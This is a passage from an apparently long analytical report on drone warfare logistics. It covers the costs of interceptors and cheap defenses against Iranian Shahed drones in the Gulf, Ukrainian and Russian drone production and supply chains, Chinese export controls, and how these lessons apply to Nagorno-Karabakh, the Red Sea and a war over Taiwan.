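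Drones worsen this shortage by using up interceptors that the defender needs for ballistic missiles. If the UAE fired two interceptors at each ballistic missile, as Grieco assumes, it fired 304 in two days. That is half of Lockheed's annual output, although the UAE also used other systems. Pilots can shoot down drones with rockets instead, but there are few alternatives to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles.

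Iran was also using drones faster than it could build them. ORF says its factories can build more than 200 Shaheds a month. RUSI's *Over 11,000 munitions in 16 Days of the Iran War* says Iran launched an average of 94 drones a day after the first four days, or about 2,800 a month. If ORF's figure is anywhere near right, nearly all of those drones came from stocks built before the war. A defender that held out until those stocks were gone would face only new production, which at ORF's rate is about seven drones a day for the whole region.

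### Did the coalition run out?

The RUSI commentary estimates that the United States, Israel and their partners used 11,294 munitions in the first 16 days, costing about $26 billion, including at least $19 billion for missile interceptors. The total includes weapons fired at Iran, so it isn't the cost of stopping drones. The estimate comes from a private database, and outsiders can't check it against actual stocks, which are classified in the United States.

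Replacing these munitions could cost more than $50 billion, according to the guest commentary. This estimate extrapolates from the US Navy's operations in the Red Sea, where replacing $1 billion of munitions cost more than $2 billion. The commentary also reported extreme cases of waste, such as eight Patriot missiles fired at one drone. Ukrainian advisers in the region said the coalition was "firing thoughtlessly".

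According to forecasts made in late March, Israel would use up its Arrow interceptors by the end of the month, and the United States would run out of THAAD interceptors and some ground-attack missiles within about a month. Horowitz and Kahn had warned earlier that Gulf states might run short within a week if Iran could keep up its attacks.

The Gulf defenses didn't collapse. The UAE was still reporting missile and drone interceptions in early April, and Pavithran's *UAE air defences intercept missiles and drones amid ongoing threats* describes more in July. The ceasefire came before the month was over, so the American forecast never got a full test. The United States fought another two-week air campaign in July, but that doesn't show how many THAAD interceptors it had left. There is also no public count of Israel's Arrow interceptors.

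Falling attack rates probably explain much of why the Gulf states lasted longer than some analysts feared. In the RUSI data, the coalition used more than 5,000 munitions in the first four days, or at least 1,250 a day, and then about 520 a day. A forecast based on the first four days would have overestimated later daily use by more than a factor of two. The defenders may also have received new supplies or saved interceptors by letting more drones through. Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* cites two officials who said that Washington was "stonewalling" some Gulf states' requests for more interceptors, so resupply can't have been easy.

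Interceptor stocks can also last until a ceasefire and still be too small. The Gulf states couldn't have rebuilt theirs by July, however many interceptors they had left in April, and some of the American interceptors might otherwise have been available for a war in the Pacific.

### Guns and jamming

Guns are the oldest cheap defense against drones. Ukraine first used Patriots against Shaheds but had too few, so it turned to weapons such as the Gepard, a German armored vehicle with two radar-guided cannons. In 2023, Germany and the United States bought all 75 Gepards owned by Qatar and Jordan to give to Ukraine.

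RUSI estimates that the coalition's guns fired 509,500 rounds in 16 days for about $25 million, or roughly $49 a round. How many drones they hit is unknown. If they hit 500, the ammunition cost about $50,000 per drone, which is more than the price of a typical Shahed but about an eightieth of the price of a Patriot missile. The supply of ammunition is also limited. Replacing these rounds would take almost 4,000 kilograms of tungsten, and China produces more than 80 percent of the world's supply. The explosives come from the same American plants that supply missile makers.

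The bigger limit is range. A gun that reaches 3 kilometers has one minute to hit a Shahed flying straight at it, and it protects nothing beyond that range. Guns therefore suit places that an attacker is sure to target, such as a radar or a refinery. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment told Neuman and Lonsdorf that the American defenses lacked this kind of protection, "something on the ground to intercept leakers". A country with hundreds of such places has to choose which ones to protect.

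Jamming uses no ammunition, but a Shahed's backup sensors and newer antennas make the drone harder to send off course. Wreckage in the UAE suggests that Iran used at least one Russian-built Geran-2 with a jam-resistant Kometa-M unit, according to CSIS. Jamming is useful as a first layer of defense, but a defender can't rely on it to stop a drone heading for a large, fixed target.

### Lasers

A laser shot costs between a few cents and a few dollars in electricity, according to ORF Middle East. That figure excludes the cost of the laser and its crew, which matters if the weapon seldom fires. Dust, haze and humidity, all common in the Gulf, weaken the beam.

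A laser also has to hold its beam on one drone until it burns through, and then turn to the next. If a laser can reach 3 kilometers and needs 15 seconds per drone, it could stop four Shaheds that arrive together, but a fifth would get through. Several lasers would stop more drones but cost several times as much.

There is little combat evidence so far of how well lasers stop drones. RUSI reports that the coalition used lasers in the war but does not say how many drones they shot down, and ORF cites a description of the lasers at American bases in Iraq as "cumbersome and ineffective". Saudi Arabia has deployed a Chinese laser called Silent Hunter. In June 2026 the UAE placed a $124 million counter-drone order with the Australian company Electro Optic Systems, which also agreed to build laser weapons in the region. The Saudi deployment and the Electro Optic Systems deals do not yet show that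 lasers can stop a large attack in Gulf weather.

### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones are cheap drones built to destroy other drones in flight. Ukraine has by far the most experience with them. CSIS puts their price at $2,000 to $4,000, and one Ukrainian manufacturer told Fox News that it can make its Sting model for as little as $1,400 (*Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*).

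Ukrainian officials put the interceptors' success rate above 60 percent, the Sting's manufacturer says 90 percent, and ORF reports that operators claim to hit 97 percent of incoming Shaheds. The lowest and highest figures could both be true if the first is the share of interceptors that hit and the second is the share of Shaheds stopped after several attempts. If each interceptor has an independent 60 percent chance of hitting, four of them will stop a Shahed about 97 percent of the time. At $4,000 each, those four cost $16,000, less than half the price of a $35,000 Shahed.

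The Ukrainian General Staff's figures for late November 2026 are more recent, at 91 percent for ordinary attack drones and 77 percent for jets, but they cover Ukraine's whole defense, including jamming and guns.

Ukraine can also make interceptor drones fast enough. It produced more than 100,000 in 2025, and its Defense Ministry reported deliveries of nearly 950 a day that December. Russia launched about 5,100 one-way attack drones that month, so Ukraine was receiving almost six interceptors for each attack drone. Yet some Russian drones still got through, which suggests that a shortage of interceptors was no longer the main problem.

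The harder part is getting an interceptor to the right place in time. Someone has to detect the drone, identify it and guide the interceptor close enough to attack, often at night. Ukraine does this with trained crews, software that combines data from radar and other sensors, and a network of microphones that pick up engine noise. Missile Matters notes that the Gulf states had no such microphone network.

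Faster drones leave defenders much less time to respond. If a radar first detects a drone 36 kilometers away and the crew needs five minutes to launch an interceptor, a propeller-driven Shahed still has about 21 kilometers to fly at launch. A jet version flying at 480 kilometers per hour would have hit its target half a minute before the launch. Iran has jet-powered drones too. The UAE displayed wreckage of one, the Shahed-238, on March 3.

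President Trump turned down Ukraine's offer of help with interceptor drones in March, saying "We don't need their help in drone defense". But in April, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar signed ten-year agreements with Ukraine that include joint production, and about 200 Ukrainian troops were demonstrating the interceptors. The agreements probably did little for the Gulf's defenses in 2026, because training enough crews and covering a coast with sensors can take much longer than opening a factory.

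### The price of the last few drones

No cheap weapon stops every drone, so the total cost of a defense depends heavily on what the defender fires at the drones that get past the first layer. Suppose 100 Shaheds worth $3.5 million attack, and the defender sends three $4,000 interceptor drones at each. The interceptors cost $1.2 million, and if each has a 60 percent chance of hitting, about six Shaheds get through.

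If the defender stops those six with one Patriot each, it spends another $24 million, and the whole defense costs about seven times as much as the attack. If it uses six Coyotes, small American interceptors that cost $125,000 each according to Horowitz and Kahn, it spends another $750,000. The whole defense then costs a little over half as much as the attack. This assumes that no Patriot or Coyote misses, which favors the defender.

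A defender can therefore bring the cost-exchange ratio below one only if it has enough cheap weapons at both layers at each site worth attacking. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can afford that variety of weapons. ORF points out that Bahrain and Oman, which have the smallest defense budgets in the Gulf, have much less. Sharing radar data and interceptors with their neighbors may be the only way they can afford a layered defense.

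## What supplies does a drone force itself need?

An army that fights with drones has to keep replacing them. It may need fewer truckloads of shells, but it needs motors, battery cells and chips from factories thousands of kilometers away, workshops to assemble the drones, and trained pilots.

### How many drones each side makes and uses

Ukraine built about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). TechRadar's *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026* reports a target for the year of 10 million rather than 7 million. These totals cover military drones of all kinds. Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025) gives a figure of 3 million for FPVs alone and quotes then defense minister Denys Shmyhal.

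The Russian figures come from Ukraine's General Staff, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). Ukraine bases its requests for help from partners partly on such estimates, so they may be too high. The American figures come from an opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America Is Fighting the Wrong Drone War*.

| Drones | 2025 | 2026 | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
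| Ukraine, all types | at least 4 million built | 7 million planned, later 10 million | Ukrainian officials |
| Ukraine, FPVs | 3 million supplied to the army | no comparable figure | Ukraine's defense minister |
| Russia, FPVs | over 4 million built | over 7 million planned | Ukraine's General Staff |
| United States | about 50,000 bought | 200,000 more planned by 2027 | The Cipher Brief |

The American plans include Drone Dominance, a $1 billion Pentagon program to field tens of thousands of cheap one-way attack drones quickly. The 250,000 drones in the last row would equal one month of Ukraine's FPV supply in 2025. The United States may never need as many drones as Ukraine, because it has aircraft and missiles that Ukraine lacks, but it would use up its stock quickly if it fought the same way.

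There are fewer figures for drone use than for production. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, a Hudson Institute study, gives an estimate of 10,000 drones used a day. Ukraine alone received about 8,200 FPVs a day in 2025, so 10,000 is probably too low for both armies together.

Ukraine's Defense Ministry counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026). If FPVs had made all of them, the hit rate for the 3 million FPVs would be 27 percent, close to the typical 30 percent given in *Drones* (Tollast 2025), a RUSI paper on supply chains. The match is partly coincidence, because reusable bomber drones made some of the hits and some of the FPVs were still in storage at year's end.

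### From the magnet to the launch site

*Building the Arsenal* is the fullest account of what goes into a Ukrainian drone. It comes from the Snake Island Institute, a military think tank in Kyiv that surveyed 30 manufacturers in 2025. The percentages in the table are from Militarnyi's December 2025 report on the institute's work. A part counts as Ukrainian in these figures if a Ukrainian company assembles it, even from foreign pieces.

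| Part | Ukrainian-made share | What Ukraine still imports for it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 85% | Carbon fiber |
| Radio and control link | 50–70% | Amplifiers, filters, complex circuit boards |
| Motors | up to 25% | Magnets, copper wire, winding machines |
| Flight electronics | up to 25% | Nearly all chips |
| Thermal camera | up to 25% | Sensors and lenses |

An FPV drone usually has four motors, so Ukraine's goal of 400,000 drones a month would take 1.6 million motors. Ukraine's largest motor factory, Motor-G, was making almost 100,000 a month in 2025, enough for about 25,000 drones. Each motor needs magnets made with neodymium, a rare earth, because cheaper ferrite magnets are too weak for their weight. China refines 98 percent of the world's rare earths and makes over 80 percent of neodymium magnets. Ukraine has rare earth deposits, but they are in territory Russia occupies.

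Ukrainian workshops assemble battery packs from Chinese, Korean and Taiwanese cells. The packs cost $90 to $130, so the battery can be a fifth of the price of a $500 FPV drone.

Some very cheap parts are hard to replace. The chip that displays speed and battery level on the pilot's video comes only from China, and Western alternatives cost much more and are harder to integrate. A power transistor costs 20 to 30 cents from China and $1 to $1.50 from an American or German company.

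Thermal sensors have the largest gap between supply and need. A Ukrainian camera maker told the Associated Press that Europe makes about 600,000 a year, while Ukraine needs 4 million (Kullab, 2026, *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*).

Each FPV also needs a warhead, which is fitted last and weighs about a kilogram, so 3 million FPVs need about 3,000 tonnes of warheads. A bad warhead wastes the whole drone. Taran (2026) reports in *Highway to hell* that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, complained that destroying one Russian command post took six FP-2 drones instead of two because suppliers had delivered poor warheads.

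Trucks bring the finished drones to the brigade, where technicians test them and set their radio frequencies. The crews then depend on the same pickups and ground robots as the infantry. If a boxed FPV weighs 6 kilograms, a Termit robot can carry about 33 of them.

Crews also need electricity. Taran, who runs a school for drone operators, argues that burning Russian fuel tankers leaves fewer generators running to charge drones. Charging takes little fuel, though. If a battery holds 0.2 kilowatt-hours and a generator produces 2 kilowatt-hours per liter, charging 30 drones takes 3 liters. The crew's antennas, screens and heaters probably use more than that, but an army would have to nearly run out of fuel before it could no longer charge its drones.

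### How much weight do drones save?

Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck parked 15 kilometers away. An FPV drone hits 30 percent of the time, and one hit is enough, so the crew needs 3.3 drones on average. Together, these weigh 20 kilograms with their packaging.

A howitzer fires unguided 155-millimeter shells, which weigh about 55 kilograms each with propellant. Suppose half of them land within 50 meters of the aiming point and a shell has to land within 10 meters to destroy the truck. The chance for each shell is:

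1 − 0.5^((10/50)²) ≈ 2.7 percent

The gun therefore needs about 37 shells, or 2 tonnes, 100 times the weight of the drones.

The ratio depends heavily on these assumptions. If an observer corrects the gunners' aim so that half the shells land within 20 meters of the target, the gunners need about six shells, or 350 kilograms. If jamming cuts the FPV's hit rate to 10 percent, the drone crew needs ten drones, or 60 kilograms. With both changes, the artillery ammunition weighs only about six times as much as the drones.

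Artillery is still better than drones for some jobs. Shells arrive within a minute or so, in fog or wind, and a barrage keeps everyone nearby under cover while friendly troops move. Tollast writes that drones are not currently a substitute for conventional artillery and air support. An army that keeps its guns for these jobs has to supply both shells and drones.

Even so, drones are light enough to change what an army has to haul. Ukraine received about 49 tonnes of FPVs a day in 2025, assuming 6 kilograms each. The 4,000 shells a day that Vershinin estimated for the Russian guns at Grozny, a single battle, would weigh 180 tonnes at 45 kilograms each. The difference in truckloads is smaller, because boxes of drones fill a truck long before they reach its weight limit.

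Long-range drones are much heavier than FPVs. Russia launched about 6,500 one-way attack drones in March 2026, according to the UK government's *UK announces biggest ever drone package for Ukraine to push back Putin* (2026). At 200 kilograms each, they would weigh 1,300 tonnes, almost as much as Ukraine's monthly supply of FPVs. But Russia launches them from well behind the front, so it doesn't have to transport them through the kill zone.

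### Chinese parts and export controls

China has tightened its controls in several steps:

- April 2022: DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, suspends direct sales to Russia and Ukraine.
- June 2023: China restricts exports of long-range drones heavier than 7 kilograms.
- September 2023: Exporters need licenses for certain drone engines, infrared cameras and radio equipment.
- September 2024: Restrictions extend to flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras.
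- April 2025: Exporters need licenses for several rare earths and some magnets.

The 2024 restrictions mainly made parts slower to arrive and more expensive. In the Snake Island Institute's survey, 29 of the 30 manufacturers still imported from China in 2025, which contradicts the institute's claim that the restrictions effectively cut Ukraine off from the listed parts. Twelve of the 30 reported delays. Some components had tripled in price by early 2024, and by mid-2025 Chinese suppliers were asking double or more for many items.

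Direct imports from China have fallen sharply as a share of Ukraine's imported drone parts:

| Period | Chinese share by value |
|---|---|
| January to May 2024 | 89% |
| January to June 2025 | about 38% |
| January to August 2026 | 28% |

These customs figures overstate how far Ukraine has moved away from China. Kullab notes that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. Ukraine's component imports grew almost eightfold in 2024, to $135 million, so a smaller Chinese share can still mean more Chinese parts. That total is only about $62 for each drone Ukraine built that year, less than the imported parts in most FPVs cost, so the customs category probably leaves out batteries, or parts that arrived by other routes.

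Some companies have reduced their reliance on Chinese components. The drone maker Vyriy bought nearly 90 percent of its components from China three years ago and now says that 70 to 80 percent are Ukrainian. Oleksandr Yakovenko of TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told Kullab that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60 percent and cut output by a similar amount. In August 2026, Ukraine reportedly obtained an exemption from European Union procurement rules so that it could keep buying Chinese components, according to CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine* (2026).

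Russia depends on China even more, but has better access to Chinese parts. Kohanets reports in *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report* that Ukrainian military intelligence found 60 to 65 percent of the components in wrecked Russian drones were Chinese. That share can't be compared directly with Ukraine's 28 percent, which measures the value of direct imports rather than the number of parts in wreckage.

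Russian companies have also bought whole Chinese factories and production lines. Yakovenko was negotiating for the entire output of a plant that made 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the plant. A similar purchase briefly helped Ukraine. A Russian customer moved a Chinese company's production lines to Russia and no longer needed to order motors, so the Chinese company offered motors to Vyriy with almost no wait.

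Russia has an advantage over Ukraine in getting fiber-optic cable, but a limited one. In August 2025, China shipped 328,000 miles (528,000 kilometers) of it to Russia and only 72 miles directly to Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *China blocks Ukraine’s last drone supply route*. The Russian shipment would fill about 26,000 spools of 20 kilometers, although some of it presumably went into telephone and internet networks. The 72 miles would fill only about six, so Ukraine must have been getting most of its cable through other countries.

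Fiber prices for Russian buyers then rose by a factor of 2.5 to 4 in 2026, while Russia's own fiber plant was closed and data centers competed for the supply, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Faces Fiber Optic Price Surge from China* (2026). Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* gives an average of 40 yuan ($5.83) per kilometer, up from 16 yuan a year earlier. In Nordsint's *Gone fishing* (2026), a Chinese vendor quoted $30 per kilometer. A 20-kilometer spool would cost $117 at the average price. At the vendor's price it would cost $600, more than many complete FPVs.

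By late 2026, both countries assemble most of their own drones, but neither has replaced Chinese magnets, and Ukraine still can't make its own battery cells or thermal sensors. A complete Chinese embargo on Ukraine would therefore badly hurt its drone production once stocks and indirect routes ran out. Tollast thought in 2025 that Chinese restrictions might not threaten Ukraine's supply in the near term, and production has kept growing since.

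### Why stored drones age badly

A radio-controlled drone may stop being useful within months, because the enemy learns to jam its frequencies or finds a weakness in its software, while artillery shells can last for decades in a dry depot. Fried writes that drones need updates to their communication, navigation and flight software every four to six weeks. Tollast cites one account that users modified the software on DJI drones 40 times in two years.

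Suppose an army uses 250,000 drones a month and keeps a million in reserve. If it issues the oldest first, each drone is four months old when it reaches a crew and has missed three or four updates. Updating all million in the depot, at ten minutes each, would take 167,000 hours, or about 80 people working for a year. By the time they finished, the first drones would be out of date again. If the enemy has started jamming the radio's whole frequency band, technicians also have to replace the radio.

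Frame and motor designs change slowly, so an army can safely store more of those parts. It can also stockpile magnets and chips, which would add protection against an embargo. Batteries lose capacity with age even when unused. Fiber-optic drones should stay useful in storage longer than radio ones because jamming doesn't affect their control link.

This is an argument for keeping factories ready to expand instead of filling warehouses. But a factory needs regular orders to keep its workers and suppliers, and an army uses few drones in peacetime. An attack may also come before production has grown, so it is still worth stocking some finished drones, even though some will be wasted.

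### How Ukraine buys drones

Ukraine buys most of its FPV drones centrally. In 2025 the Defense Ministry's procurement agency supplied 2.4 million, mostly through direct contracts with manufacturers. Central contracts give factories large, predictable orders, but a model can be out of date by the time it reaches the front.

Units can also order for themselves. In 2023, Ukrainian cities could return part of the income tax collected locally to the military units registered there, which spent much of it on drones. The government redirected this money to the central budget around the turn of 2024. In late July 2025, it launched DOT-Chain Defence, an online system for ordering drones. The system delivered 200,000 drones that year, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*. That was only about 7 percent of the year's FPVs.

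Ukrainian units also submit videos of their hits to earn points, which vary by target and can be exchanged for drones and other equipment. This system sends drones to crews that use them well and gives the ministry a large record of which models work.

It also creates bad incentives. Some soldiers have complained that crews argue over who made a hit, or earn points by striking already disabled vehicles. A video can show that a drone hit a truck without showing whether the truck still mattered. Units in quiet or heavily jammed sectors earn fewer points and can fall further behind, even if they need better drones most.

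Tax rules have held back local production too. Finished drone components enter Ukraine free of customs duty and value-added tax, but in 2025 manufacturers still paid value-added tax on materials such as motor magnets. Importing a complete Chinese motor could therefore be cheaper than building one in Ukraine.

### Pilots and technicians

A typical FPV strike takes three to six people, and a drone unit also needs a workshop to repair antennas, change radios and install new software. Training an operator takes three to four weeks, according to Fried, who considers the demand for operators a major constraint on drone warfare.

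The basic course is probably not the main bottleneck. Suppose an army has 5,000 pilots and loses 30 percent of them a year to death, injury, exhaustion or transfer. It would have to train 1,500 replacements a year, but with a four-week course, only about 115 would be in school at any time. If each trainee breaks ten drones, training would use up 15,000 a year. That is more than the combined total of the 3,000 FPVs the British Army received in August 2025 and the 10,000 drones the US Army requested that year.

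Experience is much harder to replace. Tollast reports that poor training can push an FPV's success rate far below 30 percent. If a veteran hits 45 percent of the time and a beginner 15 percent, the veteran uses 2.2 drones per hit and the beginner 6.7. At those rates, an army that loses its veterans would need three times as many drones for the same number of hits, along with the parts to build them and the vehicles to bring them forward.

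Neither Russia nor Ukraine regularly publishes its losses among drone crews, so the 30 percent is only an assumption. Each army hunts the other's crews, and Rubikon lowered its standards as it grew. New pilots also have to keep learning after the course, because the software and jamming may change again within weeks of their arrival at the front.

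## Do the lessons of Ukraine hold in other wars?

Ukraine's drone war has taken place under conditions that may not recur. The front is long, on land and nearly fixed. Neither air force can operate freely over it, and even distant targets are usually within range of a cheap propeller-driven drone. Foreign suppliers have kept both armies stocked with parts and weapons, and each side has had more than four years to copy the other's ideas.

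*The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026) summarizes a podcast in which Michael O'Hanlon, a defense specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued that drones dominate the fighting in Ukraine mainly because the front hardly moves. In a war of movement, a defender can't place tens of thousands of FPV drones along every possible route of attack. O'Hanlon thinks a war in Korea would be the closest match to Ukraine, because both sides there have fortified the same line for decades. He expects a war in the Baltic states to look quite different.

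The time a country has to build up its drone supply also matters. A country that entered a war with 50,000 FPV drones and used them as fast as Ukraine received them in 2025 would run out in six days.

The table compares these conditions with two past conflicts and a possible third.

| Condition in Ukraine | Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Red Sea, from 2023 | War over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, fixed land front | Only at the start | No | No |
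| Neither side controls the air | No, Azerbaijan soon did | No, the US and its allies did | Uncertain |
| Short distances | Yes | Yes, for the attacker | For China and Taiwan, but not the US |
| Steady foreign aid | For Azerbaijan | For the attacker | Probably cut off |
| Years to adapt | No, 44 days | About two years | Probably weeks or months |

### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

In the fall of 2020, Azerbaijan took back much of Nagorno-Karabakh and the surrounding districts from Armenian forces. Its drones were mostly Israeli models and the Turkish TB2, a propeller aircraft that carries small guided bombs. The drones destroyed Armenian air defenses and then attacked troops well behind the front, according to *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS.

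Azerbaijan announced the capture of the town of Zangilan on October 20, a little over three weeks after the war began. Zangilan is about 70 kilometers in a straight line from the old front at Horadiz, so its army advanced about 3 kilometers a day, ten times as fast as Russia advanced toward Hulyaipole.

Drones were far from the only reason Azerbaijan won the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war. Many of the Armenian air defenses were old Soviet systems that couldn't reach a TB2 drone at its usual height. Azerbaijan also flew obsolete, uncrewed biplanes over the front so that Armenian radars would switch on and reveal their positions. It had a much larger defense budget than Armenia and direct help from Turkey, and it attacked along a fairly flat river valley in the south. In early November its infantry took the hilltop city of Shusha largely on foot, in fog that reportedly hampered the drones. CNAS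 found that drones in this war and in Ukraine worked best when they guided artillery.

The TB2 is also a different kind of weapon from an FPV. Horowitz and Kahn class it with medium-altitude drones, which can cost millions of dollars each and are not disposable. Ukraine used TB2s against Russian columns in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but the drones became rare over the front once Russia had organized its air defenses.

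The TB2 has also helped a defender. In 2019 the forces of the Libyan general Khalifa Haftar, supported by Chinese-made drones, attacked the government in Tripoli. Turkey then gave the government TB2s and air defenses, which let it control the sky over the city and repel the attack. Both wars fit the view that drones help whichever side controls the air. Nagorno-Karabakh also shows that an offensive can still move quickly when only one side controls the air.

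### The Red Sea, from late 2023

The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in November 2023. They used missiles, one-way attack drones and explosive boats, and said they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. Ships on the shortest route between Asia and Europe must pass through the Bab el-Mandeb, a strait about 30 kilometers wide next to Yemen, so the Houthis could attack them without long-range weapons or a front line.

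The Suez Canal Authority counted 26,434 ships in 2023 and 13,213 in 2024. Most of the ships that stopped using the canal went around Africa. The International Monetary Fund estimated that in the first two months of 2024, trade through the canal was down 50 percent from a year earlier, while trade around the Cape of Good Hope was up 74 percent.

By the end of 2024, the Houthis had attacked more than 100 merchant ships, sunk two and killed four sailors. Roughly 15,000 or more ships used the Suez Canal in that time, so the Houthis attacked fewer than one passage in a hundred. But at the peak, insurers charged up to about 1 percent of a ship's value for a single trip, or $1 million for a $100 million ship, and many owners preferred to pay for the extra fuel to sail around Africa.

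The detour has much the same effect as moving a depot back. Even if no ship sinks, when a voyage takes 40 days instead of 30, each ship makes a quarter fewer trips, and the owners need a third more ships to deliver the same cargo.

Traffic has been slow to return to the Suez Canal. The Houthis paused their attacks during the Gaza ceasefire of early 2025, then sank two more ships in July. They paused again after the October ceasefire, but canal traffic for 2025 stayed at about half its earlier level. In January 2026 the shipping company Maersk moved one of its regular services back to the Suez route. The war with Iran began the following month and gave shipowners a new reason for caution.

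The Red Sea attacks show that drones and missiles can disrupt supply even when the other side controls the air. American and British aircraft bombed Yemen repeatedly, and warships shot down most of what the Houthis fired at them, but shipowners still didn't feel safe enough to return. Small losses are more likely to empty a commercial route than a military one, though, because a shipping company can take another route, while an army in Crimea or Pokrovsk has to use whatever roads lead there. Missiles also did much of the damage, so the attacks are weak evidence about what drones could achieve alone.

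### How far is Taiwan?

The government in Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and has not ruled out taking it by force. The Taiwan Strait is 170 kilometers wide according to Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, another CNAS study, and 180 according to Modern War Institute's *Hellscape Defense in Taiwan*. A Hornet launched from Taiwan could cover nearly all of that distance, but American forces would start much farther away.

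| Launch point and target | Distance | Cheap drones with the range |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's beaches to approaching landing craft | up to 5 km | FPVs and anything larger |
| Taiwan to a fleet 80 km offshore | 80 km | Hornet, LUCAS, Shahed |
| Okinawa to the middle of the strait | about 830 km | Shahed |
| Guam to the middle of the strait | about 2,900 km | none of these |

The last two are straight-line distances. Even Ukraine's FP-1, which flies up to 2,700 kilometers, could not reach the strait from Guam.

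A Shahed flies slowly and would take about 4 hours and 40 minutes to arrive from Okinawa. An invasion fleet moving at 30 kilometers per hour would cross the strait in under six hours, so a drone launched when the ships left port would reach them when they were most of the way to Taiwan. Launched from Taiwan's coast, the same drone would reach a fleet 80 kilometers out in 27 minutes. Drones from Okinawa could still attack ships that wait off the beaches or return for more troops, but they would need some way to find those ships.

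China's cheap drones could reach Taiwan, and perhaps Okinawa, from the mainland, while most American ones would have to be carried within range. CNAS therefore concluded in 2024 that China was better placed to use drones in an invasion than either the United States or Taiwan. It recommended that Washington consider storing short- and medium-range drones on Taiwan in advance, but warned that doing so could provoke China.

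Supplies sent to Taiwan after a war starts would probably arrive too late. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a war game that CSIS ran 24 times, with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan set in 2026. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, one of the main findings was that China's blockade would keep supplies from reaching Taiwan for weeks. The aid that has sustained Ukraine since 2022 came by road and rail through Poland and its neighbors, but Taiwan has no land border.

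### The "Hellscape" plan

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. He wanted American drones to delay the invasion until other forces could arrive. Pettyjohn and Campbell argue that the idea suits Taiwan better than the United States. Unless American troops were already on the island, their drones would need more range, which would make them more expensive and mean fewer of them.

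Their plan for Taiwan has four layers:

- **80 to 40 kilometers offshore:** long-range attack drones, explosive boats, underwater drones and cruise missiles attack the main fleet.
- **40 to 5 kilometers:** sea mines slow the landing craft and force them into narrow lanes, where groups of 15 to 20 drones attack them from several sides.
- **The last 5 kilometers:** FPVs, rockets and short-range missiles attack boats that the defenders can see.
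- **The beach:** small drones and mines attack troops and vehicles as they unload.

The plan assumes that Chinese jamming will cut most of Taiwan's communications, so weapons in the outer layer would attack any ship they found, without waiting for orders to go after the most valuable ones. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that this wastes weapons. They also assume that enough launchers and crews survive the opening Chinese bombardment, and that mobile air defenses keep Chinese aircraft from freely hunting those launchers and crews.

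Only the last two layers closely resemble the front in Ukraine. In the outer layers, the camera software that many Ukrainian drones use to find targets probably wouldn't work over open water. Pettyjohn and Campbell think the drones would need a small radar instead, which would make them more expensive.

### What 100 drones and 50 missiles could do

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that one raid with 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon antiship missiles would damage about ten ships. They multiply the number of weapons by the probabilities that a weapon works, that it gets through and hits a ship, that no other weapon has hit that ship, and that the hit disables or sinks it.

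- Drones: 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2.5 ships
- Missiles: 50 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7.9 ships

The first two chances for the drones imply that a quarter of those launched would hit a ship, which looks high. Only 10 to 20 percent of Russia's one-way attack drones, including decoys, hit their targets in Ukraine, and most of those targets were stationary. At 10 percent, the 100 drones would disable one ship. They might still be worth launching, because each one uses up an interceptor that the ships could otherwise fire at the missiles.

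By the same estimate, each missile is 6.3 times as likely as a drone to disable a ship. If a Harpoon costs $1.5 million, a drone is the cheaper way to disable a ship as long as it costs less than about $240,000. A basic Shahed costs well under that, but a drone with a radar, protection from jamming and a longer range might cost more.

One raid would do little damage to a navy with more than 140 major warships. Taiwan recently bought 400 Harpoons, enough for eight such raids, and it also has missiles of its own. But Taiwan doesn't have to sink the whole navy, because China would have to send the same ships back repeatedly to land enough troops. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, China's navy can land about 19,000 troops in one trip, while the Allies landed 156,115 in Normandy on the first day.

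Suppose China loses a fifth of its remaining landing ships on each crossing, before they unload. The first trip lands 15,200 troops, the second about 12,200, and the total never exceeds 76,000. Without losses, six trips would land 114,000. China plans to add civilian ships and could repair some of the damaged ones, so the real total could be much higher. Early losses would still matter most because they reduce every later delivery.

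### A thousand drones as a sensor net

The American wargames that made the strongest case for drones used them mainly to find ships. In TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames*, David Ochmanek of the RAND Corporation describes simulations with 1,000 drones over Taiwan and the strait. The drones flew ahead of crewed fighters, located ships and aircraft, and shared what they detected. The fighters could then attack without turning on their radars, and Chinese air defenses had to either waste missiles on the drones or let them keep collecting data.

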